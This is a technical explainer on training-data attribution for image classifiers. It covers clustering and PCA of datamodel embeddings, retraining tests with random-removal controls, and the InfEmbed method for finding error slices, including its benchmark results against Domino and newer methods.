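|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | nearly 100% |

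At σ = 0.71, which corresponds to the default in scikit-learn, the graph is almost uniform and noise can easily hide the groups. All the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian after the first then lie close to 1. At σ = 0.1, a pair with cosine similarity 0.25 gets 148 times the weight of a pair at 0.20, so small errors in the embeddings determine which links matter. The graph starts to break into tiny fragments, and many eigenvalues lie near 0. Ilyas and colleagues do not report a kernel width.

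A common rule of thumb sets σ to the average distance from a point to a near neighbour, roughly the eighth nearest for 1,000 points. In the example, that distance is 1.26, which would make things worse by giving related pairs only 1.13 times the weight of unrelated ones. Von Luxburg warns that such rules are ad hoc and can fail completely for some distributions of distances. Her first recommendation is to link each point only to its nearest neighbours instead of using the dense graph. Scikit-learn also offers this option, with ten neighbours by default. Only the order of the distances then matters, so their being nearly equal is no longer a problem. However, an image with no related images still gets ten links, so the cosine similarities of linked pairs are worth checking.

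Without normalisation, however, a cluster could form simply because its members all have small weights. Two orthogonal embeddings of length 0.1 have a squared distance of 0.02. Two embeddings of length 2 that point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarity 0.9, have a squared distance of 0.8. The RBF kernel would rate the first pair as more similar even though its members share no training data. Ilyas and colleagues do not mention normalising the embeddings before clustering them.

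### Number of clusters

Spectral clustering has its own rule for choosing k, the eigengap heuristic, which picks the k where the first k eigenvalues are small and the next is much larger. In the four-target example, the second eigenvalue is 0.073 and the third is 1.74, which correctly indicates two clusters. Von Luxburg shows on simulated data that the jump is clear when the groups are well separated and disappears as they begin to overlap. The eigenvalues also depend on σ, so k and σ have to be chosen together.

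There may be no correct number of subpopulations in a set of photographs. Airplanes against the sky could count as one group or as several, split by angle and weather. With 1,000 images and k = 100, clusters average 10 images, so a group of 60 would probably be split into about six. If the mean embeddings of two clusters are about as similar to each other as the members within each cluster are, the boundary between them is arbitrary. Setting k too low forces unrelated groups together. K-means returns k clusters even from pure noise, so getting 100 clusters is not evidence that 100 subpopulations exist.

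### Clustering within a class or across classes

Clustering each class separately prevents the clusters from simply reproducing the labels. But it cannot find features shared across classes, such as a background that appears behind both cats and dogs.

Putting all the classes into one graph does not fix this, because targets from different classes that depend on the same data can have embeddings that point in partly opposite directions. They then get a lower similarity than unrelated targets. For example, if the embeddings of a cat and a dog photographed on the same kind of sofa have a cosine similarity of −0.5, their squared distance is 3, compared with 2 for two unrelated targets. With σ = 0.5, their RBF similarity is 0.0025, compared with 0.018 for the unrelated pair.

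Using the absolute value of the cosine similarity would link the cat and the dog. scikit-learn accepts a precomputed similarity matrix but does not check that its values are nonnegative, as they must be, so passing in raw cosines is unsafe. The matrix's size also becomes a problem for larger sets. It has a million entries for one class of test images, but 2.5 billion for all 50,000 training images, which take up about 20 GB.

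### Near-duplicates and the tightest clusters

CIFAR-10 contains many near-copies. Ilyas and colleagues showed each test image to nine annotators, next to training images selected by its datamodel weights. For roughly 10% of the test images, more than half of the annotators agreed that one of the training images came from the same scene.

A test image with a near-copy in the training set may depend mostly on that copy. If several test images show the same scene, their embeddings are almost identical and form a very tight cluster. These images do depend on the same training data, but the cluster reflects how the dataset was collected, and we learn little from it about which general features the model uses. We can spot such a cluster by averaging its embeddings and checking whether one or two training images dominate the result. Removing duplicates before clustering is safer, and *Dataset Deduplication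 with Datamodels* (Liao, 2022) uses datamodels to remove them.

Ranking clusters by tightness puts near-duplicates first and favours small clusters. The average squared distance from n mutually orthogonal embeddings of length 1 to their centre is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two embeddings and 0.9 for ten, although neither group has any structure. Without normalisation, the ranking also favours clusters of short embeddings. So Ilyas and colleagues displayed the clusters most likely to look convincing, which are weak evidence about the typical cluster among the 100 in each class. A random sample of clusters, with their sizes, would have been more informative.

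### What the evidence supports, and how to test it

In the 2022 work, Ilyas and colleagues judged selected clusters by eye, with no known groups to compare them with and no score. They also did not cluster the same images by ordinary network features, which often group similar-looking photographs too. Images of the same class already have a lot in common, so many methods might group six horses facing left on grass. The experiment makes it plausible that datamodel embeddings can reveal subpopulations, but it does not show that they do so better than a method that needs less compute.

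The FMoW satellite images, which come with geographic coordinates, provide indirect support. For each test image with a training image taken nearby, Ilyas and colleagues checked whether that training image had one of the ten largest datamodel weights. Datamodels found these nearby images more often than distances between ordinary network features did, at every geographic distance threshold they tried. The quantitative comparison is fair, but it tests the largest weights of single embeddings and not the clusters.

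A proper test of the clusters needs groups known in advance. One option is the identical subclass test, which Hanawa and colleagues proposed in 2021. It merges randomly chosen classes into larger ones and trains a model only on the merged labels. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) applies the test to attribution methods, and a method passes on a test image if the training image with the highest attribution comes from the same original class. One could also cluster the embeddings within each merged class and check whether the original classes reappear.

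The adjusted Rand index can then measure the agreement. It is based on the fraction of example pairs that two groupings treat the same way, either together or apart, and is corrected for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the four-target example, putting a, b and c together and leaving d alone agrees with the true grouping on three of the six pairs, but scores exactly 0 because random clusters of the same sizes would also agree on three pairs on average. *A Dynamic Framework for Semantic Grouping of Common Data Elements* (2025) uses this index alongside normalised mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about an example's true group from its cluster.

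Scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. One candidate is DOMINO, a subgroup-discovery method that *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) uses to cluster images by a separate pretrained model's features and the classifier's predictions. That paper fits the clusters on validation images and then applies them to test images. Spectral clustering can't do this directly because its eigenvectors cover only the examples in the graph, as *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) points out. It would need another rule for new images, such as assigning each one to the cluster with the nearest mean embedding.

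Recovering merged classes may be too easy a test, since any feature extractor can separate cats from trucks. Unlike other embeddings, datamodel embeddings are meant to group examples by what the model learned from, so the test should keep appearance fixed. For instance, one could add a small coloured square to some images and train on two versions of the data, one where the square predicts the label and one where it does not. Clusters of datamodel embeddings should separate the marked test images only in the first version. Clusters based on a fixed pretrained model would be the same in both.

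The clusters should also be stable. *Targeted Data Generation* (2023), which looks for weak spots in language classifiers, runs each clustering method with five random seeds and keeps the run with the best silhouette score, a measure of how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the next one. Changing the seed tests only the clustering step, and a high silhouette score can simply reflect near-duplicates. For datamodels, a better check is to split the pool of networks in half, cluster the embeddings from each half, and compare the two clusterings with the adjusted Rand index. A stronger test is retraining, which Ilyas and colleagues did for principal components but not for clusters.

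Later work offers only partial substitutes for such a test. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) applied k-means to short gradient-based vectors to find groups of errors. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) is closer in design, but it clusters vectors that attribute a prediction to input features instead of training examples. In simulated data with planted subgroups, its clusters recovered two distinct subgroups within a single class. The same design would work for datamodel embeddings, but success with a few input features may not carry over to 50,000 noisy weights.

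## Finding shared features with principal components and testing them by retraining

Clustering puts each image in exactly one group, but the prediction for a white cat on a sofa may depend on training images of cats, white animals and sofas. Principal component analysis (PCA) can represent all three relationships because it finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most and gives every image a score on each.

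### PCA on an attribution matrix

Start with an attribution matrix whose rows are normalised embeddings, and subtract the average row from every row. The first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σ_x (θ_x · v)²,

where the sum runs over the targets and θ_x is the row for target x. Each later component maximises the same sum among vectors orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The number θ_x · v is the score of x on that component.

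A component v has one coordinate per training example, so it is a training direction, meaning a weighted combination of training examples. For an embedding θ that we have neither normalised nor centred, the score θ · v is the rate at which the predicted margin changes as we change the weight of each training image j in proportion to v_j. This change raises the predicted margin for some targets and lowers it for others. The overall sign of v is arbitrary.

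Suppose there are four training images (a white cat, a black cat, a white dog and a black dog) and four targets of the same kinds. The middle columns of the table give the targets' embeddings.

| Target | White cat | Black cat | White dog | Black dog | Species score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Black cat | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
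| White dog | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Black dog | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

The first component is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates cats from dogs and accounts for 64% of the variation. The other 36% lies along the colour component, (½, −½, −½, ½). Each target has a substantial score on both. Clustering into two groups would separate the cats from the dogs but lose the colours. PCA also relates the white cat to the white dog by placing them at opposite ends of the same components, whereas an RBF kernel would treat them as highly dissimilar.

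PCA does not guarantee one feature per component. If the white cat depended only on white animals and the black cat only on black ones, the two components would capture equal amounts of variation. PCA could then return a "white animals" direction and a "black animals" direction, or any rotation of the two. Components must also be orthogonal, but real features can overlap, so a component may blend several features.

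### What appears at the two ends

Ilyas and colleagues computed principal components from the embeddings of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, estimated at α = 50%, and scored the training and test images on each component. They displayed the highest- and lowest-scoring images for the top three components and for one drawn at random from the first hundred (the 76th).

Images at the same end of a component looked alike. In one case, they had a similar pose and colour composition. The test images at that end had the same feature as the training images, even though the test images weren't used to compute the components. Either the images at both ends had the same feature but different labels, or they had the same label and only those at one end had the feature.

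Ilyas and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff, in which some combination of training images helps the model on one subgroup and hurts it on another. This is easy to understand when the labels differ, as with white cats and white dogs, but less obvious for white cats and black cats, which share a label. In the example, the tradeoff arises because the positive end of the colour component contains black dogs as well as white cats, and the black dogs hurt the model's performance on black cats. The training images with the largest coordinates can therefore explain a tradeoff that is unclear from the highest- and lowest-scoring targets.

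### The retraining test

To check that components reflect how the networks use their training data, Ilyas and colleagues picked three at random from the first 50. For each, they removed the k training images with the largest positive coordinates and trained new networks on the rest. They then measured the average change in margin on the 100 test images with the highest scores, the 100 with the lowest scores, and the whole test set. They repeated this with the k most negative coordinates and with different values of k.

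Removing the images with positive coordinates lowered the margins of the high-scoring test images and raised those of the low-scoring ones. Removing the images with negative coordinates had the opposite effects. The effects grew with k, while the average margin on the whole test set hardly changed. The datamodels' predictions of individual effects closely matched averages over 20 retrainings.

These effects go in the directions that datamodels predict. An image with a high score tends to have positive weights on the training images where the component has positive coordinates, so its datamodel predicts that removing those training images will lower its margin. So the test partly repeats the earlier finding that datamodels can predict the effects of deliberate removals. But it also makes it unlikely that these three components came from estimation noise shared between targets, because such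 noise would have no consistent effect on newly trained networks.

The near-zero average change over the whole test set is harder to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues take it as a sign that different components have roughly independent effects, just as their vectors are orthogonal. But the average can also be near zero because many margins change in opposite directions. In the example, removing the white cat and the black dog from the training set is predicted to lower the margins of the white cat and the black dog by 0.6 and raise the other two by 0.6, so the average change is zero even though every margin changes. A direct test of independence would remove the training images for one component and measure the margins of the images that score highest and lowest on another.

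The experiment also had no control in which the same number of random images were removed. Because the effects at the two ends were opposite, a general loss of performance from having less data can't explain them, but a simple effect of class could. If one end of a component consists mostly of cats and the other mostly of dogs, removing random cats would also lower the margins at the cat end and raise them at the dog end. The main text describes the effects as changes in accuracy, but the appendix reports margins, which can fall from 6 to 4, for example, without the model making any new mistakes.

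Removing the top images is also a crude way to move along a component, because it ignores the smaller coordinates. *Patterning* (2026) uses the whole direction. It takes a matrix of how structures inside a model respond to changes in the training data and applies singular value decomposition, the calculation that underlies PCA. This pairs each direction in the data with a direction among those structures. The method then strengthens or weakens a structure by reweighting the training data along its paired direction. Shah and colleagues instead use components to compare two learning algorithms.

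### Comparison with next-to-last-layer features

If λ_i is the value of the sum Σ_x (θ_x · v)² for component i, the first k components capture the share

(λ_1 + … + λ_k) / (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)

of the variation. The effective dimension of a set of embeddings is the number of components needed to reach some chosen share. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Ilyas and colleagues used the 512 next-to-last-layer features of a ResNet-18. Ten components captured 90% of their variation (95% according to the appendix), while datamodel embeddings needed about 500 to reach half.

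The figure of ten probably has more to do with the number of classes than with the images. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers that already made no errors on their training sets. Across seven datasets, including CIFAR-10, and three types of architecture, the last-layer features of training images moved closer to the mean of their class. Ten class means, measured from their common centre, span at most nine dimensions. If the collapse were complete, nine components would therefore capture all the variation in these features, however varied the images were.

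The comparison is also uneven because a training image's datamodel embedding comes only from networks that did not train on that image, whereas its next-to-last-layer features come from a network that did. Collapse happens on the images a network trains on, so features of held-out images might well vary in more directions.

### Richness or noise?

Noise alone cannot explain why the top 500 principal components capture about half of the variation in the datamodel embeddings. If the 50,000 embeddings were independent random noise, random matrix theory implies that the top 500 components would capture only about 4% of the variation. But they would also capture about half if the real structure had just 50 directions and independent noise made up slightly more than half of the variation. The count of 500 is therefore compatible with both a very rich representation and a fairly simple one with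 a lot of noise.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* provides evidence, free of regression noise, that influences spread over many directions, at least within a single training run. The paper computes the exact influence of every CIFAR-10 training image on the loss for 500 test images, one training run at a time. With normalised rows, the best 100 directions predicted the effects of removing a random 1% of the training set with an LDS of 0.52, compared with 0.91 for the full matrix. By an approximation derived in the paper, those 100 directions preserved roughly a third of the squared length of a typical row, compared with the fifth that 100 directions would have preserved if all 500 rows had been orthogonal.

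Some of that spread may come from the random seed and disappear when we average over runs, as datamodels do. *f-INE* reports large differences in the influence of the same training example when only the seed changes.

Effective dimension also depends heavily on normalisation. Without it, the best 100 directions captured 98% of the squared size of the same influence matrix, but their LDS was only 0.34. A minority of the test images had far larger influences than the rest. In a larger sample of 1,000, a quarter of the images accounted for 99% of the total. Influences on margins should be less extreme than influences on the loss, which is nearly flat when a network is confident and correct. Even so, a count of components means little unless we know how the rows were scaled.

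### What the 76th component adds

The 76th principal component of the datamodel embeddings still had a visible feature that was consistent between training and test images, while components after the tenth for next-to-last-layer features had no visible or consistent feature. This supports the view that datamodel embeddings contain more than ten meaningful directions. Because the component was chosen at random, it is better evidence than a hand-picked example.

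This is still only one randomly chosen component, and if half of the first hundred were meaningless, a random pick would look good half the time. The photographs at a component's extremes may also look coherent simply because similar photographs have similar embeddings and tend to score high together, even on an arbitrary direction. A fairer check would mix the displays for many components with displays for random directions, and ask people who don't know which is which to judge them. The retraining test drew its three components from the first 50, so it provides no direct evidence about the 76th.

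Parallel analysis is a standard way to estimate how many components stand out from noise. In an attribution matrix, it would shuffle the weights within each column separately, which keeps each training image's weights but assigns them to random targets. Starting with the largest, we then keep components as long as each captures more variation than the corresponding component of most shuffled matrices. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that under certain conditions this selects the large components but misses smaller ones. It also requires each component to involve more than a few columns, so it could miss a component driven by two or three near-duplicates. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes that even improved versions can overlook weak components when strong ones are present.

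With datamodel embeddings, parallel analysis would count a component made of shared noise as real, because shuffling destroys correlations between targets whether they come from shared training data or from shared noise. It is safer to split the pool of networks, as before, and check whether components from one half also capture a lot of variation in the embeddings from the other.

### Testing a candidate group

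The following procedure adds the missing control to the 2022 test. It works for a component, and also for a cluster if we use the cluster's average embedding as the training direction.

1. Choose the k training images with the largest positive coordinates, and the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring test images. Write down the predicted direction of each effect before retraining.
2. For the control, count how many of the k images belong to each class and draw the same number at random from the other training images of that class.
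3. Train about 20 networks on the full training set, 20 without the chosen images, and 20 without control images, using a new random draw for each control run.
4. Compare the average margins on both sets of test images. The group passes if removing the chosen images lowers the high-scoring margins and raises the low-scoring ones by clearly more than the control does, given the variation between runs.
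5. Repeat with the most negative coordinates and with several values of k.

Other attribution work uses parts of this control. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) includes a baseline that removes random training images of the target's own class, and *STRIDE* (2026) compares the most highly attributed examples with a random set of the same size. The test also takes little compute compared with estimating the embeddings. For one value of k, testing both ends takes 100 training runs, or about an hour on one A100 GPU with the small CIFAR-10 networks from 2022.

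Failing the test is less informative than passing it. The network may rely on a feature that appears in thousands of training images, so that many images with the feature remain after a few hundred are removed. Removing more images, with a larger k, can reveal this.

### Whether the name is right

Passing the retraining test shows that these training images influence these predictions more than their classes would explain, but we may still have misnamed the feature they share. A group we call "horses on grass" might also share a low camera angle, a brown coat or a green tint, and removing the images removes all of these at once.

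People often get such names wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of images on which an object detector did badly, and asked them to describe where it failed. The researchers then collected other images matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class. Only 51% of the 136 descriptions they could check were correct. Some of the 136 were of randomly chosen errors, but even among descriptions of groups found by two specialised algorithms, only 61% were correct.

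Descriptions that fitted more of the displayed images were no more likely to be correct. For 75% of the two algorithms' groups, at least one of the three students who saw the group described it differently from the others. The task was harder in one respect than naming a component, because the algorithms tend to select images with errors and can misrepresent the wider group. In both tasks, though, the basic difficulty is that many descriptions can fit the same twenty photographs.

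We can use the retrained networks to check a component's name, because we can run them on new images without estimating more datamodels. Suppose we think a component separates white cats from black cats. We can collect new photographs of both, with varied poses and backgrounds, and compare the margins of the networks trained without the chosen images to those of the control networks. If the name is right, the margins should fall on the new white cats and rise on the new black ones. If they fall only on white cats photographed indoors, the feature probably involves the setting.

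## Finding groups of errors that share a cause in the training data

Clusters and principal components cover both correct and incorrect predictions, but someone debugging a model usually starts from its mistakes. Slice discovery means dividing labelled test data into groups, or slices, to find some where the model has low accuracy. Wang and colleagues also require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". They look for that reason in the training data with their 2023 method, InfEmbed.

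Suppose a hospital detects hip fractures with a model trained on another hospital's X-rays. The model may misread some X-rays because it relies on a pattern that the other hospital's scanner left in the training images, and others because they come from kinds of patients missing from the training data. These problems need different fixes, so a group of X-rays that mixes them is of little use, even if the model's accuracy on that group is very low. X-rays rarely come with labels for such patterns, so the method has to separate the errors without them.

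### Defining the cause of an error

InfEmbed uses the influence functions introduced earlier, with the sign chosen for deleting a training example z′. Its influence on a test example z is

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that z′ helps the model with z, and a negative value means that it does harm.

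The influence explanation of z, written E(z), is the vector of influences from every training example, with one coordinate per example, as in a datamodel embedding. Wang and colleagues treat two predictions as having the same cause if their influence explanations are close, and they look for the slices that minimise the total squared distance between explanations in the same slice.

This definition suits errors that come from the make-up of the training data. Interviews with engineers reported in *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) suggested that errors can also come from the difficulty of the task itself, as when an object is tiny or half hidden. A blurred photograph also has an influence explanation, but the training examples in it may have little to do with why the model failed.

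### Deriving a short embedding

Clustering the influence explanations directly would require vectors with one entry per training example. The Hessian H is an even bigger obstacle, because it would have about 80 trillion entries for the 8.9 million parameters that Wang and colleagues used in one experiment. They avoid both problems in three steps.

1. Run the Arnoldi iteration, a standard algorithm for large matrices. It never writes H down and needs only the product of H with one vector at a time. After P such products, it yields a P × P matrix that describes how H acts on a small set of directions.
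2. Keep the D leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of this small matrix. They give an approximate inverse, H⁻¹ ≈ M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ, where M has one column for each direction kept and λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues.
3. Put this into the influence formula and share λ⁻¹ equally between the two gradients.

The third step gives

Î(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ ∇L(z) = μ(z′) · μ(z), with μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z).

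The vector μ(z) is the influence embedding of z. It has D coordinates, and its dot product with the influence embedding of any training example is the estimated influence of that example. Wang and colleagues used P = 500 and D = 100.

The square root in μ(z) requires the eigenvalues in λ to be positive, but a neural network's Hessian often has some that are zero or negative. The approximation also keeps only the leading eigenvectors, which are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. It drops the nearly flat directions, to which the exact inverse gives the most weight.

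### Why close embeddings have similar influence explanations

Take two test examples, z_i and z_j. The squared distance between their influence explanations is a sum over the training examples:

‖E(z_i) − E(z_j)‖² = Σ_n (μ(z′_n) · μ(z_i) − μ(z′_n) · μ(z_j))² = Σ_n (μ(z′_n) · (μ(z_i) − μ(z_j)))².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Applying it to every term gives

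‖E(z_i) − E(z_j)‖² ≤ C ‖μ(z_i) − μ(z_j)‖², with C = Σ_n ‖μ(z′_n)‖².

The constant C is the sum of the squared lengths of the training embeddings and does not depend on the test examples. If two test examples have nearly the same influence embedding, their influence explanations must therefore be nearly the same too. This justifies running k-means on the short vectors, which is how InfEmbed forms its slices. (The k-means objective differs slightly from the original one, because it divides each slice's total by the number of examples in the slice.)

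The inequality does not work in the other direction, and it can be loose. Suppose there are only two training examples, with influence embeddings (3, 0) and (0, 1), so C = 10. Three test examples have embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (2, 0), so b and c are both at a squared distance of 1 from a. But their influence explanations are (3, 0), (3, 1) and (6, 0), so the squared distance between explanations is 1 for a and b, and 9 for a and c. k-means on the embeddings would treat b and c as equally similar to a, although by the paper's definition b's cause is much more similar to a's.

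We can fix this with little computation. If U is the matrix whose rows are the training embeddings, multiplying every test embedding by the square root of the D × D matrix UᵀU makes the distances match exactly. In the example, this means tripling the first coordinate. The fix requires influence embeddings for the whole training set, but we need those anyway to find which training examples harm a slice.

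### One model instead of thousands

InfEmbed requires one trained network and a few hundred Hessian-vector products, while the CIFAR-10 datamodels at α = 50% required training 300,000 networks. InfEmbed also uses gradients from the network that made the error, rather than averaging over training runs as a datamodel does.

However, influence functions, as noted earlier, predict the results of retraining much less well than datamodels do. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 2022 finding that practical influence estimates are closer to the effect of a different procedure, in which we start from the trained network, change the weight of some training examples, and adjust the parameters while penalising any departure from the network's current outputs and parameters. In the paper's tests, which included a small network trained on CIFAR-10, influence estimates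 ranked groups of training examples accurately by this measure. So "same cause" in InfEmbed is best read as "responds in the same way to small adjustments of this network". Errors in one slice need not rise and fall together when we retrain from scratch.

InfEmbed also explains the loss, whereas datamodels usually explain the correct-class margin. The loss is nearly flat when a network is confident and right, so the influence embeddings of such predictions are close to zero. Confident, correct predictions for cats and trucks therefore have similar embeddings even if they depend on entirely different training images. This helps to separate errors from easy successes, but it makes influence embeddings a poor choice for studying what correct predictions depend on. Wang and colleagues found it useful to rescale the cluster centres to the same length in each round of k-means, and suggest that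 this limits the effect of a few very long embeddings.

### What puts two errors in the same slice

The gradient has a simple form if we consider only the last layer of the network. Let x be the features that enter this layer, y the true label written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and p the vector of predicted probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the layer's weights is (p − y)xᵀ. For two examples, the dot product of these gradients is

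(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′).

The similarity is thus the product of how similar the prediction errors are and how similar the features are. This leaves out the inverse Hessian, but it gives a good idea of what affects the clustering.

For example, the model might label a photograph of a cat as a dog, with probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0 for truck. Its prediction error y − p is then (0.9, −0.9, 0). The table compares this photograph with others.

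| Photograph | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Similarity of prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another cat mistaken for a dog | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.35 |
| A cat mistaken for a truck | 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.81 |
| A cat classified correctly | 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.09 |
| A dog mistaken for a cat | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | −1.62 |

If the features are equally similar, cats mistaken for dogs will tend to share a slice, and dogs mistaken for cats will fall in a different one. Slices therefore tend to be uniform in both true and predicted labels. Domino, the subgroup-discovery method mentioned earlier, is also designed to produce such slices, but unlike InfEmbed, it requires the user to set how much weight labels and predictions get relative to the image features.

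However, every influence embedding depends on the true label, so we can't assign a new, unlabelled photograph to a slice. The clustering also uses the labels to separate mistakes from correct predictions, so some slices will have low accuracy even if their mistakes have nothing else in common. To check whether a slice reflects a real weakness, we can test a description of it on new examples, as Johnson and colleagues did.

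### Searching for slices below an accuracy threshold

Users of InfEmbed must choose the number of slices, which is hard to do in advance, and must then look through all of them for the bad ones. A recursive version, InfEmbed-Rule, asks instead for a maximum accuracy A, a minimum size S and a branching factor B. It starts with the whole test set as one group and applies these rules:

1. If the group has at least S examples and an accuracy of at most A, report it as a slice and do not divide it further.
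2. If the group has fewer than S examples, discard it.
3. Otherwise, divide the group into B clusters with k-means and apply the rules to each.

Wang and colleagues used B = 3 and saw no real difference with B = 2. The first rule keeps large failing groups together, but it can stop the search too early. If two groups of errors with different causes are in the same cluster and their joint accuracy is already below A, the search returns them as one slice. Running k-means again on each returned slice would show whether it falls into distinct parts.

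### Slice opponents

The predictions in a slice fail together. To find the training data responsible, Wang and colleagues add up the influence embeddings of the slice's members to get a vector v, and compute v · μ(z′) for each training example z′. Because influence is a dot product, v · μ(z′) is the total influence of z′ on the slice. The k training examples with the most negative totals are the slice opponents. According to the influence estimate, removing these examples would reduce the slice's loss the most.

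Choi and colleagues point out that a sum near zero may come from many weak effects or from strong effects that cancel. They divided random groups of training images of handwritten digits into two clusters each and measured how each cluster affected the loss on every digit class. In one group, the clusters had opposite effects on several digits. Effects can also cancel within a slice. If a training example badly harms half of the members and helps the other half, its total may be about zero, and it then never appears among the opponents. Checking how each opponent's influence varies across the slice is easy, since it takes only dot products.

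Opponents can also be misleading when some training examples have unusually large gradients. These examples get a large influence on almost everything, so the same outliers may turn up as opponents of many slices. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scaled all gradients to the same length for this reason.

They also trained language models with and without the texts that contain a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and checked whether influence functions picked out those texts for queries that depend on the property. On average, the influential texts were relevant, but they did not always contain the property itself. Sindlinger and colleagues used other approximations of the Hessian, so the result doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a feature common among the opponents caused the harm.

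### Results on planted errors

Wang and colleagues first tested InfEmbed on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 trained models with known faults. Its creators produced the faults by changing the training data to make a group rare, introduce a spurious correlation, or give a group wrong labels. The score is precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the group with the planted fault. In each cell of the table, InfEmbed's score comes first and Domino's second.

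| Type of data | Rare group | Spurious correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| Medical time series | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.90 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine cells and worse on wrong labels in the time series of brain activity. Its clearest gains were on rare groups of images. On spurious correlations in medical images, it led by only 0.02. Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed beat Domino in 1,219 of 1,235 settings, and that its slices were more coherent in all 1,219. But they measure coherence with the k-means objective that InfEmbed minimises, so this adds little evidence in its favour.

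SpotCheck is a benchmark of synthetic images in which the model has to detect a square. Its designers plant "blindspots", combinations of features such as background and colour on which the model fails. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its reported groups that match no blindspot. InfEmbed had a discovery rate of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot, the best earlier method, and 0.64 for Domino. Its false discovery rate was 0.15, compared with 0.07 for both PlaneSpot and Domino.

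The gain over PlaneSpot may also be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.09 for the discovery rate of 0.91. Replacing k-means made little difference. Spectral clustering had a discovery rate of 0.89, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, had 0.92. The vectors seem to matter more than the clustering algorithm.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Since 2023, papers on several newer methods have also reported better results than Domino. It is hard to tell how InfEmbed compares with these methods, because three recent papers leave it out of their comparisons. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes InfEmbed but does not test it. *GH-ESD* (2025) compares its method with Domino and several systems that describe errors in words, and *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares its method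 with four earlier methods and plain k-means.

Comparing scores across papers does not settle whether InfEmbed or a newer method is better. Yu and colleagues ran Domino on the 886 publicly available dcbench settings, all of which use natural images, and kept only the worst-performing planted group in each. Domino's precision at 10 was 0.53 for rare groups, 0.36 for spurious correlations and 0.52 for wrong labels, whereas Wang and colleagues had found 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. The new method in the 2025 paper scored 0.61, 0.47 and 0.61, close to InfEmbed's scores on natural images. But Domino's own score for rare groups differed by 0.13 between the two papers, so differences of that size between InfEmbed and a newer method mean very little when the scores come from different papers.

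Konforti and colleagues also give a reason to distrust precision at 10. They tested the methods on Waterbirds, where the model tends to fail on land birds over water and water birds over land. With an ordinary network, Domino had a precision at 10 of 0.53. But when they counted all the members of the best-matching slices instead of the top ten, only 5% belonged to the failing groups. A slice can therefore score well on precision at 10 even when almost all of its images come from outside the failing groups. Wang and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for InfEmbed on dcbench.

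On the same network, k-means on ordinary features had a precision at 10 of only 0.05. Konforti and colleagues attribute this to the features containing no information about errors. InfEmbed also uses k-means, but its vectors contain that information, which probably explains much of its success on dcbench. An informative test would compare influence embeddings with the simplest alternative that uses the same information, such as the last-layer features combined with the prediction error y − p.

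### Natural errors in photographs and news

It is easy to check whether a method finds planted faults, but these may be simpler than real ones. Wang and colleagues therefore applied InfEmbed-Rule to a standard ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which had an overall accuracy of 69%. They searched for slices of at least 25 images on which the model's accuracy was at most 40%. They found 25 such slices, which covered 954 images and had a combined accuracy of 34.9%.

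In one slice, most images showed sidewinders, which the model often mistook for horned vipers, another kind of snake. The strongest opponents were images of horned vipers. A second slice combined vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its strongest opponents came from several classes, but all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Grouping errors by true and predicted labels would not have put these two classes together. In another slice, the model predicted "groom" for images labelled "gown", and the opponents were images labelled "groom" that also showed a gown.

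For simplicity, Wang and colleagues searched for these opponents among the test images, which they treated as training images. The network never trained on them, so they can't have caused its errors. They may resemble the training images that did, since both sets come from the same source, but this experiment does not trace any error to actual training data.

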